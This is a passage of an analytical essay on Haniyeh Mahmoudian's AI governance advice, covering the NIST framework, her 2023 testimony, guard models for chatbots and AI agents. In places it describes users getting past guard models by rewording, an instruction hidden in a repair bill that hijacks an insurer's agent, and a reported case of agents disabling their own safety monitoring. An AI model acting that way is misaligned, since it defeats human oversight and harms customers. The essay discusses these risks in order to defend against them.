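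To measure, the organization tests for the risks it has found. Suppose 20 of 1,000 workers are injured in a month and the model had warned of 15 of the injuries. If it caught 10 of the 11 injuries among men but only 5 of the 9 among women, it works much worse for women, even though the overall result may seem good enough. Perhaps most of the training data came from men.

To manage the risks, the company decides what to do about these results. It can collect more data, limit the system to some tasks, launch it with a warning or drop it. After launch, the company keeps monitoring the system and needs a way to switch it off.

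The framework calls for an explicit decision on whether a system should go ahead and for executives to take responsibility for the risk. This goes further than DataRobot's 2021 posts on who decides about a launch. But the framework sets no limit on acceptable risk. Each organisation chooses its own tolerance, so a company that considers 5 out of 9 acceptable can follow every step and still launch the system.

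### What she told Congress in 2023

In her July 2023 testimony on military AI, Mahmoudian praised NIST's "notable contributions". She also repeated, with approval, the recommendation in the NAIAC's first report that the White House encourage federal agencies to adopt the NIST framework or similar processes.

Her answers to the subcommittee, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), are more practical than her written statement. She told the members that the military was not her field and drew on her business experience, so the answers are useful to other organisations.

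The Department of Defense already had ethical principles for AI, including that AI systems should be equitable, traceable and governable. Representative Ro Khanna asked what else the department should do. Mahmoudian said it had to make the principles practical, first by teaching staff what they meant for their own work and then through policies that include measurements. In the warehouse, "equitable" could become a rule that the model must catch about the same share of injuries among women as among men. Without such a rule, two managers could both endorse the principle but disagree about whether the model satisfies it.

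She wanted the teaching to vary by role. Senior leaders need to know what AI can and cannot do, while data scientists need technical training. Both groups need to be taught repeatedly because the technology changes. Her advice also applies to company boards, because a board cannot sensibly accept a risk it does not understand.

She argued that slow procurement is itself a risk, because a tool can be out of date by the time it arrives if the data have changed. She proposed a standard procedure for evaluating tools, which would make each purchase faster. A hospital group can write its questions and tests once and reuse them for every vendor, but it would still need to try each tool on its own patients, and vendors will learn to prepare for a standard test. Her employer also stood to gain from faster purchases by defence agencies.

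Mahmoudian said that oversight should depend on risk, so an AI system may choose a film for someone, but a human must make any lethal decision. Representative Matt Gaetz objected that this would limit the technology's deployment. She replied that good governance need not be an obstacle, because an organisation can apply the same standards and policies to each new use.

She was right about the policies, since the tenth impact assessment takes less effort than the first. Human review doesn't get easier in the same way. Gaetz had imagined sending 100,000 robot doctors to poorer countries. If each robot saw 20 patients a day and human physicians spent five minutes on 5% of the cases, the reviews would take more than 8,000 hours a day, or the full working time of over 1,000 physicians. That may be worthwhile, but it limits scale, and a company should budget for it from the start when building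 a high-risk system.

Another witness, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, agreed that guardrails matter but did not want the government to have to satisfy them before it could begin. Mahmoudian's approach partly meets this objection, since low-risk uses can start with little review. The two do disagree about high-risk uses, and her position is safer when a mistake is hard to reverse.

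### Do the methods exist, and do voluntary frameworks work?

Mahmoudian also told Congress that methods for reducing bias, explaining decisions, protecting privacy and monitoring models "already exist today", but that developers had not widely adopted them. If so, the main problem is a lack of will and organisation, and governance is the right remedy.

Methods exist, and she had written some of them into DataRobot's platform by 2021, but a company can have a method without knowing when a system is good enough. CEN and CENELEC began work on standards for data quality, human oversight and accuracy two months before her testimony and still had not finished them more than two years later. The delay suggests that a willing company would have had trouble showing that it had done enough, though it does not prove that the science is missing, because committees are slow for many reasons.

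She gave no figures for her claim about low adoption. Organisations reported plans to detect bias in their models in DataRobot's 2021 survey, but these plans are not tests on running models. Her claim is plausible because she worked with many customers, but it remains an impression. To test it, a survey would have to ask companies for the date and result of their last bias test, because almost any company can truthfully say it takes bias seriously.

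There is even less evidence that voluntary frameworks reduce harm. No study appears to have compared harmful errors at organisations that use the NIST framework with those at similar organisations that don't. Such a study would be hard to do well, because careful companies are more likely to adopt a framework and would probably have fewer accidents even without it. Companies that monitor their models also find more faults, so they can appear more error-prone.

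The case for the framework therefore depends on its logic, which is that a company using the measure function looks for faults it might otherwise miss. That supports using the framework, but it gives little reason to expect the framework to restrain a company that would rather not find those faults. Europe's technical standards will also be voluntary, but a provider that follows them gets a legal presumption that its system complies, so even a reluctant company has a reason to follow them.

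### A federal foundation and the state of US law

Mahmoudian thought some matters needed more than voluntary measures. In an undated remark to the trade publication EE Times, reproduced by the expert directory Qwoted, she said "we still need the foundation from the federal government". Her example was privacy, which she said practically everyone in the country is entitled to. A foundation normally leaves room for states to add stricter rules, but she did not say in the remark whether she would have allowed that.

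In 2021 Mahmoudian was optimistic about federal law, telling ZDNET that the US was "moving in the right direction" and pointing to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have brought the US closer to the EU's approach. The bill did not become law, and the federal government has since put much of its effort into limiting state rules. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in July 2025, according to Legal 500's *United States Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for lawyers. That December, President Trump issued an executive order asserting federal authority to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to obey the state laws that apply to them unless a court or Congress overrides them.

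In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress put forward a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), it would set rules for AI companies on matters such as cybersecurity, the workforce and catastrophic risks. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it.

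The objection about small firms that Mahmoudian raised in 2021 has also come up in debates over state laws. She thought the burden on those firms should be balanced against the harm to applicants. CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What’s Next* describes how business groups argued that Virginia's bill on high-risk AI would create obstacles and uncertainty, especially for small businesses. Some consumer organisations that supported the bill's aims complained of loopholes. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it, which leaves applicants with whatever protection older laws give them.

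The lack of detailed rules can be a problem for companies as well as a relief. In *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (March 2026), the law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that a company can prove good governance under defined rules by showing that it complied with them, but that this is harder under the administration's planned federal minimum, which would override state laws and lacks technical specifications. This supports what Mahmoudian told ZDNET about the value of clarity. It also gives US companies a practical reason to follow the NIST framework and keep the records, since they may have to convince a court or a customer that they were careful.

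## Generative AI: her 2023 advice and how it holds up

A company can test a hiring model by comparing the model's scores with how well new hires perform. Generative AI is harder to test because users can ask it almost anything and many different answers may be acceptable. Mahmoudian gave her main advice on it in a signed DataRobot post, *Potential Risks of Generative AI According to NAIAC*. The post is undated, but she links to committee files from November 2023 and calls the meeting that approved them recent, so she probably wrote it around the end of that year.

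### What she took from the committee's finding

Her subject was NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), an October finding based on a hearing that August. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists the speakers as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and IBM's Francesca Rossi. The AI futures working group, which Mahmoudian co-chaired, ran the hearing, so she may well have helped write the finding. But NAIAC doesn't name the drafters, and the committee voted on the text, so its wording is weak evidence of her own views.

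NAIAC divides the risks by time. Near-term risks, such as discrimination, intrusive surveillance and job losses, are already causing harm. Long-term risks include concentrated power, autonomous weapons, and a superintelligent system that acts against human values. Mahmoudian keeps this division in her post and writes that the long-term risks may never materialise but that "we should prepare for their potential impacts".

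She also sorts the risks into societal, economic and catastrophic ones. The societal risks she lists include mass-produced misinformation, unforeseen harm from a system with a clear goal, and AI systems that bypass their safeguards. NAIAC's example of unforeseen harm is a system built to increase clicks that ends up polarising society. On economic risks, she discusses inequality and repeats NAIAC's caution that a job's exposure to AI doesn't mean the job will disappear. The catastrophic risks she lists include bioweapons, cyberattacks and threats to democracy. NAIAC observes that many catastrophic risks are extreme forms of the other risks.

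The finding ends with measures that experts had proposed, including licences for some AI systems, third-party checks, safety standards that high-risk products must meet before launch, and "kill switches". Mahmoudian leaves these out and instead explains how customers can use DataRobot's platform, which she calls "a beacon in navigating these challenges". Leaving out licensing is understandable in a post for companies, since it is a matter for governments, but any company could require a system to meet a safety standard before launch and make sure it can switch the system off.

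### The controls and the stages they serve

Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about claims. Mahmoudian's main controls would apply to it as follows.

| Control | What it would do for the insurer | Lifecycle stage |
|---|---|---|
| Guard models | Check questions and answers for abuse, personal data and unrelated topics | Deployment |
| Correctness score | Estimate whether each answer is right, based on users' feedback on earlier ones | Monitoring |
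| Approval workflow | Keep the chatbot offline until the people responsible sign off | Between testing and deployment |
| Event logs | Record important events in the chatbot's deployment | Deployment and monitoring |
| Text drift | Show how customers' questions are changing | Monitoring |

Drift matters because the insurer tested the chatbot on the questions it expected. After a flood, customers may start asking whether they can sue their builder. The insurer can then block legal questions or return to development to prepare the chatbot for them. Drift monitoring is less useful against a single fraudster, whose questions will barely change the pattern among 100,000 customers.

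Most of these controls take effect only once the chatbot is running, partly because the insurer probably rents its language model from another company and cannot inspect its training data. MIT Sloan describes research that distinguishes such "embedded" risks from the "enacted" risks that come from an organisation's own choices. An insurer can do little about embedded risks except choose its model carefully and retest when the vendor changes it. DataRobot's platform helps with the choice because it works with language models from different suppliers.

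But before building anything, the insurer could still ask which customers a wrong answer would hurt most. Mahmoudian's team had recommended impact assessments for this purpose two years earlier, but her 2023 post does not mention them.

### What guard models and correctness scores miss

A guard model checks a generative model's inputs or outputs for unwanted content. Mahmoudian describes guards that keep a chatbot on topic, detect bias and toxic language, and find sensitive data. She also wants companies to monitor and update the guards, which is good advice because people who want to get past them will keep trying new wording. She gives no figures for how well the guards work.

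A hypothetical example shows why a company should ask for them. Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guard that catches 95% of those stops 950 and misses 50. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, it blocks 9,990 of them. More than nine in ten of the blocked prompts are harmless, and some may come from people who badly need an answer, such as a customer describing injuries from an assault.

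The 95% is also less reassuring against a determined user. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 different wordings has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A second guard on the answers would help, though a trick that gets past one guard may get past the other. The insurer should therefore limit repeated attempts and keep confidential files where the chatbot can't access them.

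The correctness score works differently. Users rate the chatbot's answers, and DataRobot's software uses the ratings to train a separate model that predicts whether a new answer is right. The score is that model's prediction, although Mahmoudian writes that it shows the language model's level of confidence.

Users can judge only some answers well. A customer knows whether the chatbot found the right form, but she usually doesn't know whether her policy covers water that came up through a drain. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and customers notice only 30, the insurer will train the score on 70 wrong answers that nobody marked as wrong. To correct for this, the insurer could ask experienced claims staff to check a random sample of answers every week and use their verdicts for training too.

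### Comparison with NIST's 2024 profile

In July 2024 NIST published a profile that applies the four functions of its risk framework to generative AI and lists twelve risks. Mahmoudian's controls address several of them. Guard models can reduce hateful content and leaks of personal data, and a correctness score can help with confabulation, NIST's term for false content presented confidently. Leaks matter a great deal to an insurer. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Poses Unique Risks to Data Security, NIST Warns*, an article on the draft profile, highlights the disclosure of health, biometric and location data.

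NIST puts more weight on what happens before launch and after a failure. It recommends red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and asks organisations to record and disclose incidents. Mahmoudian's post covers neither, so an insurer that followed only her advice could launch a chatbot without red-teaming it. She wrote the post more than half a year before NIST published the final profile, but her committee, NAIAC, was already familiar with incident reporting, since it proposed a federal pilot scheme for it in November 2023.

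The platform she describes also measures the system much more closely than its effect on people. It tracks speed, cost and readability, and a false but clearly written sentence about flood cover would score well on all three. NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) cites research that found a similar imbalance, in which 86% of generative AI evaluations looked at what a system could do, not at how people interact with it or how it affects society. The insurer could measure the effect on its customers by checking whether those who asked the chatbot gave up valid claims more often than those who telephoned.

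### Her position on catastrophic risk

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to find a way, within four years, to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the TechRepublic article *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (Crouse, 2023), Mahmoudian called the effort encouraging and said that long-term risks were "essential" to consider when setting research priorities and policy. She added that "focusing exclusively on these futuristic concerns" could overshadow present problems such as privacy and bias.

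Eleven days later, members of Congress asked the witnesses at her hearing about Elon Musk's estimate that artificial general intelligence, or AI with a human's general abilities, was five to six years away. According to the House Armed Services Committee record, Mahmoudian called this "aspirational" and said the field was heading in that direction but "obviously, not in 5 years". She still wanted investment in safety research to proceed in parallel. The five-year period ends in July 2028, but AI has advanced so quickly since she spoke that a company should not plan around her forecast.

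In her post on generative AI, she approvingly quotes a two-sentence statement from NAIAC, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), which says that arguments about existential risk should not distract from existing risks or crowd out AI's benefits. It does not also warn that today's problems might crowd out preparation for worse ones. She was more balanced in her own comments to TechRepublic, saying that people should work on both at once.

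The best reply to the committee came from a witness at her own working group's hearing. Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, estimated that misuse could threaten democracy and national security within one to three years, and that loss of control could come "maybe in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty". He wanted governments to adopt adaptable regulation quickly, negotiate internationally, starting with China, and fund research into defences against rogue AI. These measures take years, so a government that waits for clear signs of danger could act too late.

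Mahmoudian's approach to ordinary models supports Bengio here. Her team started impact assessments before modelling because changes are easier to make early than late. That reasoning is stronger for irreversible harm. An employer can retest a biased hiring model and reconsider the people it rejected, but there is no such remedy for an engineered pandemic.

However, in its 2024 document on safety, NAIAC called the evidence about such catastrophes "largely speculative" for now, while biased models are already causing harm. That justifies continuing to work on bias, but not delaying work on catastrophic risks. The same document cites an estimate that safety makes up only 2% of AI research, so both kinds of safety work could grow a great deal without taking money from each other. They compete more directly inside a company. An insurer with a three-person governance team should have the team test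 its claims chatbot rather than work on treaties, which are a job for governments.

Another disagreement is about where control should apply. Mahmoudian told TechRepublic that a "one-size-fits-all approach is not applicable" because evaluation depends on how people use a system. DataRobot's unsigned companion post, *Open Source AI Models*, draws a similar conclusion about law. It argues that governments should regulate uses rather than penalise the development of models, since one language model can summarise patient charts, suggest treatments and help doctors write to patients. Regulating uses makes sense for a hospital, which a regulator can inspect, but it works badly against a criminal who secretly plans a cyberattack with a model, because the developer may be the only one able to prevent that use.

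Relying on developers' good intentions also has a weakness. Fortune (2025) reported that both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left the company in 2024, a year after the announcement that Mahmoudian had found encouraging.

### AI agents as a test of her advice

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks, often through its user's own email, shopping or work accounts. Mahmoudian wrote her post about systems that answer questions. She has no known public statements from after 2024, so any judgement about agents has to be inferred from her earlier advice. Her current job is unclear, because The Org, an unverified directory, lists no employer after DataRobot, while an undated Qwoted profile still places her there.

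Suppose the insurer now lets its chatbot change customers' bank details and pay small claims. A guard model that reads only the conversation will not flag "Your payment is on its way", even if the agent has just sent the money to a thief. A claimant could also hide an instruction to the agent in a repair bill. The correctness score would come too late, because the customer would give it after the money had gone. Small errors also add up. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one mistake.

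Approval and logs adapt better. The insurer should require a new approval whenever it gives the agent another power, because the agent it approved in March could only answer questions. The log should record every action, the account the agent used and the instruction it was following. The insurer can then find out what happened and may be able to reverse it. Drift monitoring should follow the agent's actions as well as the customers' questions, so that someone notices a sudden rise in changed bank details.

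In her congressional testimony, Mahmoudian said that people must be able to monitor a system, track how it makes decisions, and intervene or correct its course. This principle is more general than the product features and fits agents better. For an agent, it has to include the power to stop the agent partway through a task.

Mahmoudian listed systems that get around their safeguards as a risk in her 2023 post, and that concern has held up well. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). But her post does not explain how to protect safeguards from the system they are meant to control. An agent with permission to change its own logs or switch off its guard model could do either by mistake or because someone has tricked it.

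A company can prevent much of this when it sets up the agent, since MIT Sloan classes the permissions it grants as an enacted risk. The insurer could keep the logs and the off switch in a separate system that the agent cannot change. It could also apply Mahmoudian's rule that oversight should depend on risk. The agent could then pay claims of up to €200 alone, but a person would have to confirm every change of bank details. That person should call the customer on a number already on file, because someone who only reads the agent's request may approve a convincing fraud.
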